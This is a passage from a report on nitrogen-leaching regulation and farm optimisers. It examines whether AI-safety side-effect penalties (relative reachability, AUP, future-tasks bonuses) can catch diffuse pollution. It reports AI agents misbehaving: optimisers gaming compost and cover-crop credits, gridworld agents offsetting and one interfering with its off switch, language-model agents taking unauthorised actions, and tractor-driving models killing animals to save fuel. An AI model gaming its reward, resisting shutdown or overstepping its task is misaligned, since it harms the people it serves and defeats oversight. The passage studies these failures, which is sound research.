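This matters most for a fixed limit, and less when a regulator compares farms using the same data or follows a region over time. A rule should therefore specify its data source as well as its number. If the source changes, the regulator should calculate the figure from both the old and new sources for a few years.

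### What optimisers change

A farm optimiser could greatly improve application data. When software controls a spreader or a drip line, it can log the time, place and amount of every application. The log would show whether a farmer fertilised just before a storm, which A−R cannot show. It would also let an inspector compare purchases with use. If a 100-hectare farm bought 20,000 kg of nitrogen and its machines logged 16,000 kg, the other 4,000 kg should still be in the shed. If it isn't, the farm probably applied an unlogged 40 kg per hectare.

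The operator or the software vendor holds the machine's log, and a regulator will see it only if the law or a contract requires them to share it. Logs can also be wrong. A machine may record what it was set to deliver and not what came out, and it does not measure how much nitrogen a load of manure contains. A farmer could also spread some fertiliser with an older machine that keeps no log. Farmers do have a reason to keep accurate records, because an optimiser that uses false ones will give worse recommendations. But a farmer could avoid this problem by keeping a second, false set for the regulator.

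The panel suggests looking first at the 10 to 20% of growers with the highest figures. Overuse could be harder to spot this way if most farms in a region use the same optimiser and it recommends too much nitrogen, because their surpluses would all be similar.

An optimiser that has to meet an A−R limit would also look for the cheapest way to lower the reported number. The Central Coast's rules offer several:

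- Only 5% of the nitrogen in some composts counts towards A. A farmer could apply 200 kg and report 10. Microbes release some of the other 190 kg in later years, but it never enters the accounts.
- A winter cover crop can earn a credit for 97% of the nitrogen it contains, although that nitrogen stays in the field. The next crop can use it, but the rules give the grower no reason to cut fertiliser to match.
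- A ranch's figures are combined. If alfalfa counted like any other crop, one hectare with a surplus of −476 kg would cancel the surplus from six and a half hectares of walnuts.

The panel supports the compost and cover-crop credits for good reasons. Most of the nitrogen in such compost cannot leach in the first year, and cover crops protect nitrate from winter rain. Some growers say they now plant two to three times as much cover crop as before. But the credits were designed for people who choose among a few familiar practices. An optimiser could use all the credits at once, every year, while nitrogen builds up in the soil. The panel also names alfalfa as a candidate for separate rules, which would close the third gap.

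### Sensors and satellites

Nitrate sensors work well in rivers and drains, where water flows past the instrument. Iowa runs a network of them. They are harder to use in a field, because water sinks along many paths and each instrument samples only a small patch. A farm would need several instruments, and the regulator would have to estimate how much water drained as well as how much nitrate it contained.

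Remote sensing can measure the crop but not the nitrate below it. Satellite images can indicate which crop is growing, how much leaf it has and whether a farmer has grown the cover crop they claim credit for, so they are most useful for checking R. According to the AG Information Network of the West's *USDA Looks to Modernize How It Builds Crop Estimates* (2026), fewer farmers now answer the US Department of Agriculture's surveys, and the department is looking to satellites to strengthen its data. Better yield estimates would improve surplus estimates, but satellite images cannot show how much fertiliser a farmer applied.

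### An agent that pays to measure

Most of the simulated agents in earlier experiments received their data free. Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis (2025), in *To Measure or Not*, made an agent pay instead. The three researchers, at Wageningen University, trained it to grow Dutch winter wheat in the simulator WOFOST. Each week it chose a nitrogen dose of up to 60 kg per hectare and decided which measurements to buy. Its weekly reward, in kilograms of wheat per hectare, was

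reward = grain growth − 2 × nitrogen applied − 10 if it fertilised − cost of measurements

Because Dutch law limits nitrogen, the agent could apply no more than 200 kg per hectare in a season. The weather and the crop's growth stage were free. The other measurements had these prices, based on how much work each one takes:

| Measurement | Cost (kg of wheat) | Average purchases a year | Purchases a year when free |
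|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf area | 5 | 5.5 | 23.9 |
| Soil moisture | 5 | 4.8 | 25.2 |
| Nitrogen taken up by the crop | 20 | 0.6 | 19.9 |
| Nitrogen in the soil | 20 | 0.3 | 26.9 |
| Crop biomass | 25 | 0.2 | 24.2 |
| A random number | 10 | 0.2 | 23.5 |

Baja and colleagues trained ten agents for each set of prices and tested them on 16 years of weather not used in training. With free measurements, the median yield was 7.86 tonnes per hectare. With realistic prices, it was 7.46 tonnes, compared with 7.30 for a fixed schedule of three equal doses. When every measurement cost 60 kg of wheat, the agents bought almost none and the median yield fell to 6.63 tonnes.

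The advantage over the fixed schedule is small. At realistic prices, the measurements cost the equivalent of about 77 kg of wheat a year, nearly half of the 160 kg gain in yield. The uncertainty ranges for the two yields also overlap widely. The simulated measurements were perfect and available immediately, whereas real soil tests have errors and take time.

All the agents learned to apply the full 200 kg, so the legal limit, not the measurements, determined how much nitrogen they used. Better information still reduced waste because it raised yields, and a bigger harvest removes more nitrogen from the field. If the grain contains 2% nitrogen, the best median yield removed about 25 kg more nitrogen per hectare than the worst.

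Leaching was neither in the reward nor on the list of measurements. Even if it had been on the list, an agent rewarded only for yield would have had no reason to measure it for the neighbours' sake. A measurement is worthwhile only if it can change a decision in a way that raises the reward by more than the measurement costs. For example, agents checked the random number about as often as anything else when it was free, but almost never when it cost 10 kg of wheat. A leaching figure might have helped show that the crop was running short of nitrogen, but the agent would then have used it to decide when to apply more.

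A charge for measured leaching would not solve this by itself, because if an agent pays only for leaching that it measures, the cheapest choice is never to measure. The regulator would have to make measurement compulsory or charge every farm for an assumed amount unless it proves a lower one. With an assumed 50 kg per hectare and a charge of $5 per kilogram, a farm that leaches 30 kg would gain from any reliable measurement that costs less than $100 per hectare. Farms that leach more than 50 kg would not measure, so the regulator would have to set the assumed amount high.

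## Can the side-effect penalties of AI safety research detect a diffuse harm?

A charge on leaching works only if somebody has identified leaching as a harm. AI safety researchers have looked for penalties that need no list of harms and instead discourage an agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. If such a penalty worked on a farm, a developer could limit nitrate losses without measuring or pricing them.

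### The vase problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward depends only on moving the box. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but a real room contains too many fragile things to list.

They suggested a general penalty on change, which researchers now call an impact measure or impact regulariser:

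reward = task reward − λ × deviation from a baseline

The baseline is a reference state of the world, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. This assumption is reasonable for a living room, but less so for a catchment that farms have polluted for decades. They also called side effects a proxy for what people really care about, negative externalities.

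### Three ways to measure impact

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured how many states of the world the agent puts out of reach:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

In a predictable world, R(x, s) is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to s and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent cannot reach s from x, R is 0. An agent that pushes a box into a corner can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else, so it receives a larger penalty than an agent that pushes the box to one side.

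Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which they generated at random. Q is the most reward the agent could still earn on a goal after a given action:

penalty = sum over goals of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

The scale is the sum of Q(doing nothing) over all the goals. AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its own off switch gains ability.

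Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned the penalty into a bonus for staying able to do other jobs later. In a predictable world it is

bonus = β × average over future tasks of γ^max(n, n′)

where β is the weight on future tasks, n is the number of steps the agent would need for the task, and n′ is the number an imaginary agent would need if it had followed the baseline all along. The real agent loses some of the bonus if it ends up worse placed than the imaginary one, but gains nothing by ending up better placed.

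### How the measures did in tests

The early tests used gridworlds, which are tiny worlds of squares. In one puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent can push a box into a corner from which it can't be retrieved. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues showed that agents' behaviour depends heavily on the baseline, the state with which the penalty compares the world. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with relative reachability or AUP penalties took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase from the belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back to break, which researchers call offsetting. A stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, avoided both problems.

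In 2019, Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation (AUP) agent passed all five of their gridworld tests. Relative reachability passed three, and an ordinary learning agent passed two. The AUP agent had a perfect model of its world, and a version without one interfered with its off switch. Turner and colleagues attribute AUP's advantage over relative reachability to its stepwise baseline and its penalty on gains, and expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if given both features.

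The future-tasks experiments counted unwanted acts per episode. The last two rows use a neural network to approximate the bonus.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For keeping the start reachable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

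An exact calculation with the baseline brought every figure to zero, but it ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a large grid whose cells live or die according to the rules of Conway's Game of Life. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained AUP agents on it with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. They scored side effects by how much an agent disturbed green cells that its task reward ignored.

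| SafeLife task | Side effects, compared with an agent without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. However, Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same grids used for training, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training grids.

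### Side effects in language-model agents

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found side effects in agents built on language models. It tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2% included an unauthorised action, such as changing the wrong record. Among the runs that achieved the user's goal, the figure was 12.8%, and a test that checks only for success would miss these unauthorised actions.

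*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on a simulated farm, where each model drove two tractors to bring in maize. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it with no penalty or go around it, which usually used 2 units of fuel out of about 200. With instructions to behave morally, the share of animals killed ranged from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also the best harvester, to 98.8% for GPT-4o mini. Without the line about morality, all six models with reasoning switched on killed more than 84% of the animals. With the moral instruction in place, adding four lines about how the tractor works raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's kill rate from 4% to 39%.

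The harm in HarvestBench is about as easy to notice as a side effect can be. The tractor stops, and the model reads which animal is ahead and what it would cost to spare it. A model running a fertiliser spreader would get no such warning about a well that will be polluted in ten years, so a general instruction to behave well would probably protect the well even less reliably than it protects the animals.

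### What should the field be compared with?

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that side-effect penalties often take a world in which the agent does nothing as their baseline. On a farm, doing nothing could mean that nobody fertilises, that the farmer repeats last year's practice, or that the farmer follows a legal norm. To see how much the choice matters, suppose that an impact measure counts only leaching on the invented field and that λ works out at $5 per kilogram. An optimiser that maximises profit minus this penalty would recommend these rates:

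| Baseline | Leaching at baseline (kg/ha) | Nitrogen if only increases count (kg/ha) | Nitrogen if any change counts (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fertiliser | 10.0 | 144 | 144 |
| Last year's 180 kg | 42.4 | 180 | 180 |
| Last year's 200 kg | 50.0 | 180 | 200 |
| Legal norm of 162 kg | 36.2 | 162 | 162 |

Using last year's practice as the baseline protects existing pollution. If the farmer applied 200 kg last year, cutting to 180 would earn $8 more and prevent 7.6 kg of leaching, but a penalty on any change, like AUP's, would charge $38 for the improvement. Last year's practice is still a natural choice, because in 2020 Krakovna and colleagues defined the baseline as what happens by default rather than as a safe course of action, and a farmer without the software would still fertilise.

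A legal norm works like a cap, so whoever sets it has already decided how much nitrogen to allow. The no-fertiliser baseline gives the best rate here, but it is a strange default for a farm. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing can be disastrous when a task needs continuous control, such as driving on a motorway. Leaving a field unfertilised is less dangerous, but it reduces the yield from nearly 11,000 kg to 6,000 kg.

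### Does one application register?

The table is based on a measure that counts only leaching, but a general impact measure counts every change. Compared with no fertiliser, 144 kg of nitrogen adds 4,608 kg of maize and 20.7 kg of leaching, so most of the change is in the harvest.

Relative reachability and the future-tasks bonus would register almost no side effect from fertilising a field. A fertilised field can be used for nearly everything an unfertilised one can, so the agent loses no useful options on the farm. The field can usually be used for more as well, and neither measure penalises improvements.

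AUP does penalise them, but the size of the penalty depends on how far ahead the comparison runs. An agent that skips this week's dose can still apply it next week, so a one-step comparison shows little change in the best attainable harvest. If the comparison runs until it is too late to fertilise, the attainable harvest falls from 10,608 to 6,000 kg and AUP registers a large impact, nearly all of it from the change in the maize harvest. A high enough λ would eventually bring the rate down to 144 kg, but it would do this by penalising good harvests, so it would also discourage better seed. In SafeLife, raising λ too far made the agent stop moving.

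Lindner and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general terms. Impact can be good, bad or neutral, and nobody can tell which by measuring its size without first specifying what has value.

### Delay, hidden wells and thousands of farms

Even a measure that includes the well could miss the harm because it comes late. With weekly steps and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a typical value in the experiments, a change ten years away counts for only 0.5% of its full size. Turner and colleagues' planning agents in the 2019 gridworlds looked nine steps ahead, which would be only nine weeks on a farm with weekly decisions. SafeLife's designers dealt with a milder form of this problem. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that the benchmark keeps running the grid after the episode ends and averages the later states, so that slow effects can show.

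The stepwise baseline also fails to reward an agent for preventing delayed harm from its earlier actions. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that leaves a house to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, and from then on a broken vase is the default, so it has no reason to close the door behind it. Planting a catch crop in autumn is like closing that door. Once surplus nitrate is in the soil, leaching is the default, so the agent gains nothing by planting a crop to take up the nitrate, and under AUP the planting could even count as impact.

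Comparing with the start of the season would fix this, but it can bring back offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues suggest preventing offsetting by rewarding every state in which the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no such final state and instead give rewards along the way. CropGym, for example, gives a weekly reward for grain growth.

The penalty also depends on what the agent can observe. The SafeLife agents saw a window of 25 by 25 cells, and their auxiliary goal came from those observations. If a farm agent's goals come from rainfall, leaf area and soil moisture, none of them directly rewards clean groundwater. A simulator can supply the leaching figure during training, as it did for Tao and colleagues, but the penalty is then only as accurate as the simulator.

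The greatest difficulty is the number of farms. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 one-hectare copies of the invented field lie above one aquifer, and 350 mm of water drains through each every year. If every farm applies 144 kg of nitrogen, the water reaching the aquifer contains 8.8 mg of nitrogen per litre, within the American limit of 10 mg. If every farm applies 180 kg, it contains 12.1 mg. If only one farm increases from 144 to 180 kg, the average rises by 0.0003 mg.

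Suppose one auxiliary goal is a well that meets the limit. Whatever the last farm does, the well meets the limit if the other 9,999 farms apply 144 kg and exceeds it if they apply 180 kg. Each agent's measured impact is zero in both cases, so all 10,000 can choose 180 kg and together push the well over the limit without any of them being penalised. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the general point that avoiding side effects is much harder in open societies, where small changes can add up and cross thresholds.

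A goal that weights every milligram equally would avoid the threshold, because 10,000 tiny penalties add up to the right total. But a neural network would have to estimate the concentration to about one part in 36,000 to detect one farm's effect. That effect is far easier to measure below the farm's root zone, where leaching rises from 30.7 to 42.4 kg.

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) studies robots that do no harm alone but cause it together. Its method starts with a joint penalty and divides it according to how the harm would have changed if each robot had acted differently. This is workable with a few warehouse robots, but with 10,000 farms and a threshold for harm, changing one farm's behaviour makes no difference. Somebody also still has to measure the joint harm, as with an ambient charge.

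### Which failures can better goals repair?

| Failure | Possible repair |
|---|---|
| Harm comes after harvest | Longer horizon and slower discounting |
| Catch crops earn nothing | Baseline at the start of the season, with some risk of offsetting |
| Agent does not observe leaching | Simulated leaching in training; no direct check in the field |
| Others' losses do not count | Auxiliary goals for neighbours and water |
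| A bigger crop counts as impact | Only a decision about which changes are bad |
| Each farm is too small to cross a threshold | Only a penalty per kilogram, or a joint penalty |

*Be Considerate* (2021) proposes the repair in the fourth row. Its agents also consider the future welfare of others in the environment, including passive processes such as waterways. This comes closer to capturing externalities than measuring only the agent's own abilities, but someone still has to decide whether the waterway matters and how much.

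The last two failures are inherent in any measure that ignores value and evaluates one agent at a time. A developer could avoid both by giving AUP minimising leaching as its only auxiliary goal and applying no fertiliser as the baseline. The penalty would then be λ × (leaching − 10), which is a leaching charge with a constant subtracted. But this requires the developer to specify the harm, which a general measure was meant to make unnecessary.

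Impact measures can still be useful on farms. Erosion and compaction reduce what the field can grow in later years, so a future-tasks bonus with a long enough horizon could detect them even if the developer had never thought of them. But a farmer who owns the land already has a reason to avoid most harms of this kind.

### Penalties that name the harm

On the invented field, four rules each lead a profit-maximising optimiser to apply 144 kg of nitrogen: a charge of $5 per kilogram leached, a charge of $1.44 per kilogram applied, a charge of about $1.73 per kilogram of surplus (if the grain contains 1.2% nitrogen), or a hard cap. The rules give different results when somebody sets the charge or cap wrongly, or when prices change.

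| Rule | Nitrogen if the number is half as large (kg/ha) | Nitrogen if it is twice as large (kg/ha) | Nitrogen if maize rises to $0.24 per kg (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaching charge | 160 | 120 | 160 |
| Input charge | 162 | 108 | 163 |
| Surplus charge | 161 | 115 | 161 |
| Cap | 72 | 180 | 144 |

Setting a charge too high does more damage than setting it too low by the same factor, and the input charge is the most sensitive to such errors. Doubling the input charge costs society $32.40 per hectare, the same as having no charge, while doubling the leaching charge costs $14.40. As nitrogen use falls, each further kilogram cut prevents less leaching, so the leaching charge gives farmers less incentive to keep cutting, while the incentive from the input charge stays the same.

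If the regulator instead misjudges the damage and calculates every rule from the wrong figure, the rules do equally badly. At an estimate of $2.50 per kilogram, all four result in 160 kg.

When the maize price rises to $0.24, extra nitrogen produces more value, and the best rate for society is 160 kg. The leaching charge reaches that rate without being adjusted, while the cap holds nitrogen at 144 kg and costs society about $9 per hectare. But if the aim is to keep nitrogen in a well under a legal limit, the cap does better, because the charge lets leaching rise from 30.7 to 35.6 kg. A cap can also become too loose: if maize fell to $0.12, the charge would reduce nitrogen to 130 kg, while the cap would still allow 144 kg.

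Only the leaching charge also responds to soil and application date, but it usually relies on simulated leaching, and an optimiser can exploit the simulator's errors. For software already running on a farm, an input charge inside the reward is safer where the simulator is doubtful, and the leaching charge is better where somebody has checked the simulator against measurements.

Experiments with language models suggest that penalising a specific harm reduces it but does not eliminate it. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents did favours for one another that sometimes harmed absent teams. A penalty on that harm cut its rate from 43.9% to 24.1% in the situations designed to provoke it, but the rate of favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. *RLVP* (2026) tested a penalty with no reward for the task itself, and task success fell to zero in every run. An optimiser that only minimised leaching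 on the invented field would likewise apply no nitrogen, and 10 kg would still leach.

### Letting the weight adjust itself

Constrained reinforcement learning avoids choosing the charge in advance. The developer sets a limit on leaching, and the training process raises the charge while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it, but never below zero, while the agent is under it:

new charge = old charge + step size × (leaching − limit)

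With a limit of 30.736 kg, which is the leaching at 144 kg of nitrogen, and a step size of 0.3, the invented field gives:

| Round | Charge ($ per kg leached) | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Leaching (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 180 | 42.4 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 153 | 33.5 |
| 3 | 4.32 | 148 | 31.9 |
| 4 | 4.67 | 146 | 31.3 |
| Eventually | 5.00 | 144 | 30.7 |

The method required someone to choose the limit, but it did not require knowing that the damage was $5. If maize rose to $0.24, the charge would rise to about $8.89 and nitrogen would stay at 144 kg. The method therefore acts like a cap when prices change, but it limits leaching rather than fertiliser, so the agent can also comply by choosing better dates.

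Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, combine a similar rule with an AUP-style penalty. Several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks, score each action, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a cautious baseline action. The weight on the penalty rises after an observed failure and falls otherwise:

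new λ = old λ + step size × (loss − target rate)

The loss is between 0 and 1. If a farm could tolerate excessive leaching in one year out of ten, a bad year would raise λ by 0.9 steps and a good year would lower it by 0.1 steps. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually falls to the target or below, as long as enough caution can prevent the harm.

Both conditions in that guarantee are hard to meet with nitrate. A real farm has only one growing season a year, so "eventually" could mean decades, and a season's nitrate loss may not be visible until long afterwards. Even a cautious agent may exceed the limit, because the invented field leaches 10 kg without any fertiliser and nitrogen stored in earlier years keeps arriving. If the limit is below what leaches anyway, the weight rises without end and the agent stops fertilising.

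Among farm optimisers, CyclesGym comes close to constrained reinforcement learning with its optional limits, but the published fertilisation experiments maximise profit alone. Baja and colleagues imposed a fixed nitrogen cap, which is simpler because it has no weight to adjust.

A simulator can provide many seasons and show leaching immediately, so training can meet the limit easily. But errors in the simulator affect the fertiliser rate more under a limit than under a fixed charge. If the simulator showed only half of the leaching that fertiliser adds, the optimiser would apply 160 kg with a fixed charge of $5. With the limit, simulated leaching would stay below 30.7 kg at every profitable rate, so the charge would stay at zero and the optimiser would apply 180 kg. If the simulator doubled the added leaching, the optimiser would apply 120 kg with the fixed charge and 102 kg with the limit.
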